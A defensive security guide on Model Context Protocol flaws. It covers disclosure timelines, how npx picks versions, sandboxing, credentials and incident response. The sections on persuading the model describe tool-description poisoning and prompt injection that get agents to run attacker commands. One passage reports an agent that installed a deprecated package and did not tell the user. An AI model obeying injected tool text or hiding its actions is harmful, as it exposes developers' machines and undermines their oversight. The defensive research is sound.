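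JFrog can assign CVE numbers itself, so it didn't need mcp-remote's maintainer to request one. MITRE published the record at 12:41 UTC on 9 July. GitHub published its own advisory less than three hours later and reviewed it that evening, according to the copy in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. GitHub sends dependency alerts only for advisories it has reviewed. The security company Snyk added its entry, *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package* (2025), on 14 July, so a team that relied only on Snyk may have waited five days longer.

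Anomaly took 30 days to fix OpenCode, which isn't slow. But The Hacker News reports that the code change was described as a refactor, and that neither it nor the release notes mentioned a security flaw. Anomaly didn't request a CVE because it considered malicious servers outside its threat model.

A better argument for a quiet release is that attackers also read release notes. Anomaly isn't reported to have made this argument, which stopped applying on 19 October, when Pillar Security published the details. From then on, attackers could read how the flaw worked, but OpenCode users still had no advisory.

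Even if a maintainer rejects a report, the finder can still ask MITRE for a CVE number, and the maintainer can have the record marked as disputed. That would have given scanners an entry to check against without settling the argument about the threat model.

### What a scanner can match

A dependency scanner compares the packages a project uses with a list of advisories. In shortened form, this is the part of MITRE's record for mcp-remote that makes the comparison possible:

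```json
{
  "packageName": "mcp-remote",
  "versions": [
    { "version": "0.0.5", "lessThanOrEqual": "0.1.15", "status": "affected" }
  ]
}
```

A scanner that finds mcp-remote 0.1.12 in a project can flag it from this entry alone. OpenCode's sign-in flaw has no such entry, so version 1.18.32 passes the scan. Pillar warned that companies might not realise they need to upgrade, according to Poireault.

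The scanner also has to find the package. A project normally lists its packages in a dependency file, but an MCP client usually starts mcp-remote through `npx`, from a line in the client's own configuration.

| Program | Does an advisory name it? | Is it in a dependency file? | Does a dependency scanner flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mcp-remote as a project dependency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old mcp-remote started through `npx` | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
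| OpenCode 1.18.32 | Not for this flaw | Sometimes | No |

The version an advisory lists as fixed may fix only part of the problem. GitLab's scanner database has an entry for CVE-2026-22812, the flaw in OpenCode's control interface. The official fix, version 1.0.216, only changed which websites could connect, according to the Dutch news report *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren* from Security.NL. OpenCode kept starting the interface automatically until version 1.1.10, so a scanner would have stopped warning after an upgrade to 1.0.216 even though the interface was still running.

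### Servers that will never get a fix

Some MCP servers have flaws that nobody plans to fix. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs' research into coding sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have recalled the package name from its training data. The sample includes only sessions where this mistake occurred, so it doesn't show how often agents make it.

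Glow Labs found four serious flaws in Anthropic's old reference servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a browser. A hostile web page can trick the agent into starting a different program, and the developer's permission to browse is enough to let that program run. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025.

The flaws have no CVE numbers, so tools that rely on those numbers miss them. Other security tools miss the servers too. Software that monitors a computer for suspicious behaviour records a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine. A software inventory lists installed applications, so it omits a package started through `npx`.

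Warnings don't reliably stop an agent either. In one session, the agent looked up a package, was told it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. The owners can't delete the packages, because npm allows that only for a package with one owner, under 300 weekly downloads and no other public packages depending on it. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in a week.

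### From report to fix

Veria Labs published dated timelines for four of its reports from 2025. Only the Cloudflare timeline includes the date of the fix. For the other three, the table gives an upper limit on the time to a fix, counting to the day of the public advisory or of Veria Labs' own article.

| Product | Reported | Days to triage | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| use-mcp (Cloudflare) | 19 June | 6 | 11 |
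| MCP Inspector (Anthropic) | 23 June | 26 | At most 75 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 12 July | 3 | At most 73 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 26 July | 2 | At most 59 |

Triage is when someone at the company checks a report and decides how to handle it. Anthropic took 26 days to triage the Inspector report and three days for the Claude Code report, so it is hard to predict a report's wait from the company alone. Four reports from one finder are too few to rank the companies.

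Cloudflare, Anthropic and Google all run programmes that pay for vulnerability reports, so Veria Labs had somewhere to send its findings. Veria Labs could not find a similar channel for Cherry Studio.

#### When two people report the same flaw

HackerOne, which handles incoming reports for Anthropic, closed the Claude Code report as a duplicate after two days. Anthropic reopened it the next day and later paid Veria Labs $3,700. Veria Labs doesn't explain the mistake, but it is easy to make with this kind of flaw. Claude Code first passed the address to `cmd.exe` and then to PowerShell, so two reports could look alike even though fixing one flaw would not fix the other.

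Google checks for duplicates only when it decides on a payment, so Veria Labs learned after 40 days that Google was already tracking the Gemini CLI flaw. The late check was frustrating for Veria Labs but safer for users, because Google could not close the report as a duplicate before assessing it.

A duplicate report also shows that the flaw is easy enough for several people to find. Oligo's report on the MCP Inspector's proxy reached Anthropic 23 days after another researcher's, and Obsidian Security found the Gemini CLI flaw too. Attackers may be looking in the same places, so a second report is a reason to release the fix sooner.

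### How a fix reaches other products

Anthropic's block on dangerous addresses in the TypeScript SDK protects only applications that adopt a release containing it, and some applications stay on an old major version. mcp-remote uses version 1 of the SDK, and its last release, 0.1.38, came out in February 2026, according to *mcp remote*, a page from Zuplo, which sells API management software. If the SDK's developers fix something only in a later major version, mcp-remote won't receive the fix without further work.

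**Through a library.** OpenCode took about ten months to adopt the fixed version of `open`. Scanners can miss a library bundled into a program. Claude Code's package, for example, contained the entire program in one file, so a tool that looks for separately installed libraries wouldn't have found the SDK.

Veria Labs credits the automatic updaters in Claude Code and Gemini CLI with spreading the fixes quickly. But an updater helps only while the developer keeps releasing fixes. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in four coding agents, and Google deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). Existing copies of Gemini CLI will therefore stay vulnerable.

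AIR's flaw also shows how an updater can deliver an attack. The flaw affected plugins, which are add-ons that a marketplace ties to one reviewed version of their code. The agents requested that version but didn't check that they had received it, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had already installed the plugin, without any action from them. For these two agents, the attack worked only with code hosts that allow a certain kind of branch name, and GitHub doesn't. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0.

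Qwen Code is a coding agent forked from Gemini CLI, so it had the same sign-in flaw. Its developers copied Google's fix soon after it came out. A fork has its own name and version numbers, so an advisory for the original won't match it. The same applies to separately published variants such as `@wix/mcp-remote`, which Pkg Stats, a site that lists npm packages, shows at version 0.0.6. An alert for `mcp-remote` won't cover that variant, so its users have to check its code for the fix themselves.

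### Which version `npx` runs

A typical configuration entry names mcp-remote without a version:

```json
"args": ["-y", "mcp-remote", "https://mcp.example.com"]
```

According to npm's documentation, `npx` first looks for the package in the current project and uses whatever version it finds there. The version that runs can therefore depend on the folder in which the client starts the server. If the project doesn't contain the package, `npx` installs it in a folder inside npm's cache.

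`npx` normally prompts before installing a package, but it skips the prompt when its standard input isn't a terminal, as when an MCP client starts it. The developer therefore won't be asked to approve a new version, even if the entry omits `-y`.

The `npx` documentation doesn't specify when `npx` reuses a cached copy of a package named without a version. It describes a setting, `prefer-online`, that forces a check for updates, which implies that `npx` doesn't always check. mcp-remote's README recommends writing `mcp-remote@latest` to make `npx` check every time.

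A version range doesn't guarantee that `npx` will fetch a new copy either. One npm user, jeff-an (2024), reported that `npx` kept running a cached version even though a newer one was within the requested range. Clearing npm's cache with the usual command didn't help, and the problem appeared only on some machines.

| Entry | What `npx` runs | Does a fix arrive? | Does a malicious release arrive? |
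|---|---|---|---|
| `mcp-remote` | The project's copy, a cached copy or the newest | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| `mcp-remote@latest` | The newest release | At the next start | At the next start |
| `mcp-remote@0.1.38` | That release only | After someone edits the entry | No, unless that release is malicious |

Pinning, which means naming one exact version, protects against releases like the postmark-mcp update that copied people's email to an outsider. But an entry pinned to mcp-remote 0.1.15 will still be vulnerable years after the fix. Leaving the entry unpinned is a poor compromise, because the developer can't predict which release will run.

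For most developers, it works best to pin an exact version and raise it on a regular schedule. Waiting a few days before installing an ordinary release gives researchers time to catch a malicious one. The poisoned Tensorlake release was the latest version for only about 36 minutes. Developers should install security fixes without waiting, but they can do this reliably only if maintainers label them. A team with this policy would have treated OpenCode 1.18.33 as a routine refactor and kept the vulnerable version for a few more days, or longer if it updates rarely.

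### How long old versions stay in use

No published figures show how long people kept using vulnerable versions of mcp-remote. DepScope's count of 309,453 weekly downloads covers every version. DepScope also rates the package as safe, with no known vulnerabilities, but that rating applies only to the newest release.

Glow Labs' figures suggest that old MCP software can stay in use for a long time. The deprecated packages it counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, according to Help Net Security, and five of them are among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. The figures cover abandoned packages, not old versions of maintained ones, and many of the downloads may come from automated builds. They still show that a notice on a project's page doesn't end its use.

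Running a copy that `npx` has cached doesn't trigger a new download, so even download counts for each version would miss machines that run an old copy every day. A company can find those only by checking the machines themselves.

### A procedure for maintainers

1. **Give finders a private way to report.** GitHub lets a project accept private reports, and a security policy in the repository can link to them.
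2. **Test a duplicate before closing it.** Run the new report's example against the version that contains the planned fix. If it still works, the report isn't a duplicate.
3. **Request a CVE while preparing the fix.** A maintainer can do this from a draft advisory on GitHub, which is also how Model Context Protocol gets CVE numbers for the specification and the official SDKs. The advisory needs the exact package name, the affected versions, the fixed version and the operating systems.
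4. **Label the release.** A maintainer who considers the flaw out of scope can still describe it. For OpenCode, two sentences would have been enough: "On Windows and WSL, a remote MCP server could run commands during sign-in. Update from 1.0.137–1.18.32 to 1.18.33."
5. **Tell the people who copied the code.** This includes the developers of known forks and of products that bundle the package.
6. **Mark the old versions as deprecated.** This command adds a warning to every release of a package before 0.1.16:

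```sh
npm deprecate my-proxy@"<0.1.16" "Security fix: update to 0.1.16 or later"
```

The deprecation warning doesn't block installation, and when an MCP client runs `npx`, it will probably end up in a log that nobody reads. It is still worth adding for people who install the package by hand and for teams that check for deprecated packages.

A maintainer who wants to hold back technical details for a few weeks can still label the release as a security fix and give a date for the full advisory.

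### A procedure for teams

A team has to check the agents themselves, the servers and proxies in their configuration, and the copies that `npx` has stored.

**1. Checking each agent's version.** Anyone who uses OpenCode on Windows or WSL needs version 1.18.33 or later, and `opencode --version` prints the installed version. When a program has several advisories, users need at least the highest fixed version. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* lists fixes in 0.14.1 and 0.16.6, so someone who stopped at 0.14.1 would still have the flaw fixed in 0.16.6.

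**2. Search the configuration files.** On macOS and Linux, this command lists files in the home directory that mention mcp-remote or one of the reference servers:

```sh
grep -rlE --include="*.json" --include="*.toml" \
  "mcp-remote|@modelcontextprotocol/server-" ~ 2>/dev/null
```

The results will include some unrelated package files. Shared repositories need the same search because they may contain a `.mcp.json`. The search also finds forks whose names contain `mcp-remote`, but not forks with other names.

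**3. Find out which version `npx` has stored.** The commands below print the version of each cached copy of mcp-remote, in PowerShell and in a Unix shell:

```powershell
$cache = npm config get cache
Get-ChildItem "$cache\_npx\*\node_modules\mcp-remote\package.json" |
  Select-String '"version":'
```

```sh
grep '"version":' "$(npm config get cache)"/_npx/*/node_modules/mcp-remote/package.json
```

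Any version below 0.1.16 has the sign-in flaw. An old copy is harmless unless something runs it, and comparing the results with the entries from the previous step can show whether anything does. A WSL machine needs both commands because Windows and Linux keep separate caches.

**4. Replacing servers that have no fix.** `npm view <package> deprecated` prints a package's deprecation notice, if it has one. An archived server may not have a notice, so it helps to check its repository too. Glow Labs recommends switching to a server run by the service's owner, such as GitHub's own, and approving one server per service so that an agent doesn't have to choose between several.

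**5. Update the entries and restart the clients.** Pin each entry to a fixed version. A running proxy keeps using the old code until its client restarts it. Developers who can't update yet should remove any remote servers the team hasn't vetted, as The Hacker News recommends for OpenCode.

**6. Check again.** Repeat the version search after the restart. Then assign one person to read the release notes for each pinned package and update its version, since otherwise nobody will notice the next fix.

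## Limiting the damage if a server does run code

Updates fix only known flaws. A hostile server may exploit one that nobody has reported, and a malicious local server doesn't have to exploit any, because a developer who installs it is already running its code. The remaining defences limit what malicious code can reach.

### Vetting servers before connecting

HTTPS and vetting can keep out impersonators and servers that were hostile from the start, but not a vetted server that an attacker later takes over. They also don't stop a website from attacking a helper program such as the MCP Inspector's proxy.

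Vetting servers by eye is hard. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on assessing the risk of open-source servers, reports that people widely struggled to recognise malicious servers in user studies by Song and colleagues.

Scanners don't reliably catch malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two open-source scanners on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. mcp-scan, which mainly examines tool descriptions, caught four of the 120. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the server's code and configuration, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned tool descriptions and two of the ten with misleading tool results.

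mcp-scan also has to start a server to scan it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Teams should run it in a disposable virtual machine.

A company can enforce its vetting with an allowlist. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends a list of approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly rechecks. The Codex example in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Network Security* (2026) lists both a name and a command for each permitted server. The command matters because a malicious repository can reuse a trusted name.

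An enforced list of approved servers blocks unlisted servers that a repository, an install link or the agent itself adds, as long as the agent can't edit the list. It doesn't stop an approved remote server from sending a malicious sign-in address.

### Running servers, proxies and clients in a sandbox

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process, such as which files it can open. A container also gives the process its own file system and network. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but doesn't require, that clients start local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. Claude Code, for example, starts them with the user's full access.

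Developers can add a container themselves in the configuration entry. This one starts a file server that can read one project:

```json
"files": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": [
    "run", "--rm", "-i",
    "--network", "none",
    "--read-only",
    "--cap-drop", "ALL",
    "-v", "/Users/ana/projects/site:/work:ro",
    "team/files-server:1.4.2",
    "/work"
  ]
}
```

- `-i` keeps standard input open, which the stdio transport needs.
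- `--network none` removes network access.
- `--read-only` and `--cap-drop ALL` stop the server from changing the container's own files and remove its special system privileges.
- `-v` shares one folder, and `:ro` makes it read-only.
- `team/files-server` stands for an image that the team has built and checked.

An entry that runs a server in Docker does not necessarily isolate it from the user's machine. Zhao and colleagues describe a malicious entry that does this but shares the user's whole disk with the server. None of the three clients they tested checked entries for dangerous settings, and their configuration attack worked every time.

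Shen and colleagues warn against giving a server access to the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, because the server could start a new container with the whole disk attached. They also describe a server that escapes by writing a script to a shared folder and running it on the host.

A proxy such as mcp-remote can run in a container too. The developer then has to copy the printed sign-in address into a browser and make the callback port reachable from outside the container. If a malicious sign-in address makes the proxy run a command, that command runs in the container, where it can still read the proxy's stored tokens.

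The table shows whether each boundary would contain the attacker's code or command.

| Route | Local server or proxy in a container | Sandbox around the agent's shell commands | Whole client in a container or virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proxy opens a hostile sign-in address | Yes | No | Yes |
| The client itself opens one | No | No | Yes |
| A local server is malicious | Yes | No | Yes |
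| A website reaches the client's control interface | No | No | Yes |
| The agent adds a server to its own configuration | No, because the new entry sets its own command | Only if it uses a shell command and the sandbox blocks the write | Yes |
| A server persuades the agent to run a shell command | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the last column depends on what the container shares with the host. Some editors also pass links from a container to the host's browser, so a developer should check that a hostile link can't reach the browser that way.

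Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* lists several ways to sandbox all of Claude Code, including containers, virtual machines and a lighter tool called the sandbox runtime, which is still in beta. The runtime blocks writes to a project's `.mcp.json` and Git hooks. But Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder, and a compromised session could use that access to add a server that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. Anthropic advises users to block writes to the paths from which Claude Code loads configuration.

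Windows needs particular care because most of the full command attacks worked there. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. WSL alone doesn't isolate code from Windows, because Linux programs in it can start PowerShell on the Windows side, as in the OpenCode sign-in flaw. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox can block this on WSL2 only if the user has installed the optional seccomp filter. A separate virtual machine gives stronger protection.

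### When a server persuades the model

A hostile server can also get a command to run without exploiting a flaw in the client's code:

1. The client fetches the server's list of tools and passes their names and descriptions to the model.
2. One description contains an instruction, such as running a setup command before using the tool.
3. The model takes this as part of how the tool works and asks to run the command.
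4. The agent runs it under the developer's account, with or without an approval prompt, depending on its settings.

Tool results can carry instructions in the same way. The attack works through remote servers and fully updated clients.

An attack can work without the model calling the malicious tool. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes MCP-ITP, an attack that steers the model towards a legitimate tool with high privileges. Another attack, ShareLock, splits its content across several tool descriptions, so a reviewer who reads each one separately may miss it.

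The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation. After the second use, the server changed the description to one that led the client to leak messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. Running the malicious server in a container wouldn't have helped, because the client fetched the messages.

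Zhao and colleagues measured how often such attacks worked on Claude Desktop, Cursor and fast-agent, an open-source agent framework. They used five of the leading models of 2025 and tried each attack 15 times with every combination of client and model they tested. The ranges below show the lowest and highest success rates among the models.

| What the server did | Claude Desktop | Cursor | fast-agent |
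|---|---|---|---|
| Ran malicious code at start-up or inside a tool | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Returned malicious tool results | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gave misleading information about itself | 100% | 100% | 67–100% |
| Poisoned a tool description | 100% | 0–100% | 100% |
| Added instructions to data it supplied | 100% | Not tested | 0–100% |

The first row is unsurprising, because a local server runs code by design. In the second row, the models passed harmful content on to the user, so that row doesn't measure how often a tool's output leads an agent to run a command. The study also assumes that the client has no flaws, which excludes attacks like the one on mcp-remote.

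The variation in Cursor came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which resisted the poisoned description there but followed it every time in fast-agent. Giving fast-agent Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions a client gives its model) cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 6.7%, or one attempt in 15. But two other models followed the poisoned description every time in Cursor, so a good system prompt isn't a dependable barrier.

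Newer models may do better at these tests. But in October 2026, a file planted by Forever Security got Codex to install an attacker's server in most attempts, so current agents can still act on hostile text.

A sandbox around the agent's commands helps even when the model doesn't recognise an attack. If the model issues a command to read a protected key or contact an unknown server, the operating system blocks the access.

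The defaults differ between agents. Codex runs with network access off and a sandbox that typically limits it to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, and if a command fails inside it, the agent may retry outside. These settings turn the sandbox on and close both gaps:

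```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

To test the sandbox, a developer can ask the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which creates an empty file in the home directory. The command should fail unless the developer has allowed writes there. Typing it at Claude Code's shell prompt isn't a reliable test, because those commands usually run outside the sandbox.

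A sandboxed command can still change the project's files, and the developer may later run them outside the sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't cover the tools of other MCP servers, so it wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp attack.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

Removing long-lived credentials from a machine limits how far an attacker can get, though it doesn't stop code from running by any of these routes.

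One way to limit the damage is to keep the real credential in a separate service that gives the agent narrower access. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy holds the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues limited credentials inside it. OpenAI recommends a similar separation for agents that run code in a developer's own environment, because that code can read any key in the environment. The key OpenAI puts there can only be used to connect the environment.

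Hostile code can still use the narrower access while it runs. For example, if the agent can push to a repository, the attacker can too. Moving package releases to an automated build removes the publishing token from the laptop, but an attacker who can change the source may still get a release out, as with dforge-mcp.

Some credentials have to stay on the machine. Codex and Claude Code can both make chosen files unreadable to the agent's commands, but Claude Code's restriction doesn't apply to local servers. For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol advises clients to request only basic permissions at sign-in and more when a tool needs them, so that a stolen token gives an attacker less access.

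The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few software teams will follow this advice strictly. A reasonable compromise for someone who maintains a popular package is to keep the credentials for publishing it off any machine where an agent runs.

### Restricting outgoing connections

The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy that allows only specific addresses. The proxy can stop a client from connecting to an unknown remote server. It can also stop hostile code from downloading more tools from unlisted addresses or sending stolen files to them. It doesn't prevent a malicious package already on the machine from running.

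An attacker can also send data through a permitted service. For example, a filter that allowed the email service would have let through the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent. If the filter allows GitHub, an attacker could upload files to their own repository.

The network filter should be combined with file restrictions. Anthropic explains that a compromised agent could send out SSH keys if its network access isn't limited, and could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access isn't limited.

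### Recording which process started which

A process record may be the only way to find out later which route an attacker used, though it doesn't block any of them. The record should include each new process's parent, command line and start time. Windows can log all three, but an administrator has to turn on logging of the full command line.

In the mcp-remote attack, the log would show Node.js starting PowerShell with a block of base64 text. PowerShell's script block logging records the decoded script. An ordinary sign-in through an old version of `open` looks similar at first, so the programs PowerShell starts next are a better sign of an attack. During a sign-in, it normally starts a browser, not another shell.

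Process logs don't show why an agent ran a command. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company's security team combines alerts from its computers with Codex's logs, which include the user's request, tool activity and approval decisions. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its parameters. Teams should send these logs to another machine as they are written, because code running under the developer's account could edit local copies.

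### What MCP security products miss

Companies can also use security products made for MCP. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 of them against 49 attacks, grouped by the part of the system best placed to stop each attack. The products gave the most protection around tools, and much less in the client application and the network connection. Only one product covered man-in-the-middle attacks, and only two covered the mcp-remote flaw.

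The researchers judged coverage from what each product was designed to do and didn't run the attacks. AIM-Guard-MCP, one of the two products credited with covering the mcp-remote flaw, works by influencing the agent's decisions. That is unlikely to help, because mcp-remote opened the sign-in address without involving a model.

The study's text and tables also give different percentages for network protection. The gap in protection may be less serious than it looks, because the list leaves out general defences such as HTTPS, which prevents most man-in-the-middle attacks. The comparison is still a good reason not to treat an MCP scanner as a substitute for fixing or isolating the client.

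### Responding after a machine connects to a hostile server

If the malicious server was remote and every client had the relevant fixes, the server may have received only tool arguments and a sign-in token. In that case, the team should revoke the token and check whether the agent ran any commands the developer didn't expect. If a client had a sign-in flaw or the server ran locally, the team should assume that the attacker's code ran and follow these steps.

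**1. Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it from every network but leave it switched on, because shutting it down destroys evidence in memory. Don't restart the AI client, which may start the hostile server again. List the running processes and their parents, in PowerShell or a Unix shell:

```powershell
Get-CimInstance Win32_Process |
  Select-Object CreationDate, ParentProcessId, ProcessId, CommandLine |
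  Sort-Object CreationDate | Format-List
```

```sh
ps -eo lstart,ppid,pid,command
```

These commands miss processes that have already finished, so the team also needs the process logs.

**2. Identify versions and connections.** Record the versions of the client, the proxy and any copies that `npx` has cached. Copy the configuration files and logs to separate storage, and find the date of the first connection. Then search network logs for other machines that contacted the same server, and block its address for everyone. An inventory of MCP tools and versions, which the NSA recommends keeping, makes identification much faster.

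**3. Replace credentials in order of reach.** Do this from a clean machine, or the attacker may steal the new ones too. Start with credentials that could harm the most people:

| Order | Credential | Who is at risk | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package publishing tokens | Everyone who installs the package | Releases since the first connection |
| 2 | Code-hosting tokens and SSH keys | Users of the code, colleagues and build servers | Commits, build settings and newly added keys |
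| 3 | Cloud credentials | Customers and production systems | New accounts, keys and running machines |
| 4 | Company sign-ins and MCP tokens | The developer's accounts | Recent sessions and connected applications |
| 5 | Keys for single services | That service's data and budget | Unusual use |

The team should revoke each old credential as well as issue a new one, and end active sessions. If the code ran in a container, the team can start with the credentials inside it, but should check shared folders and the Docker socket before concluding that credentials outside it were not exposed.

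**4. Checking published packages and persistent entries.** The team should compare every release since the first connection with the source code it intended to publish. A valid certificate of origin isn't enough, because the malicious dforge-mcp release had one. If a release is malicious, the team should withdraw or deprecate it and warn its users.

The next step is to look for anything that would start the attacker's code again, including server entries in every AI client (the SANDWORM_MODE worm changed four), agent hooks, `AGENTS.md` files, shell startup files, Git settings and editor tasks. Shared repositories need checking too, since a committed `.mcp.json` could spread the attack to colleagues.

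**5. Rebuild the machine.** The team should reinstall the operating system, because deleting the files it has found doesn't prove there are no others. It should check source code before restoring it, and review the contents of the home directory and the synchronised settings before copying the whole directory back or turning synchronisation on. It should also install fixed versions of the clients before reconnecting any servers. The team can delete a disposable container and start from a clean image, but it still has to check any folders the container could write to.
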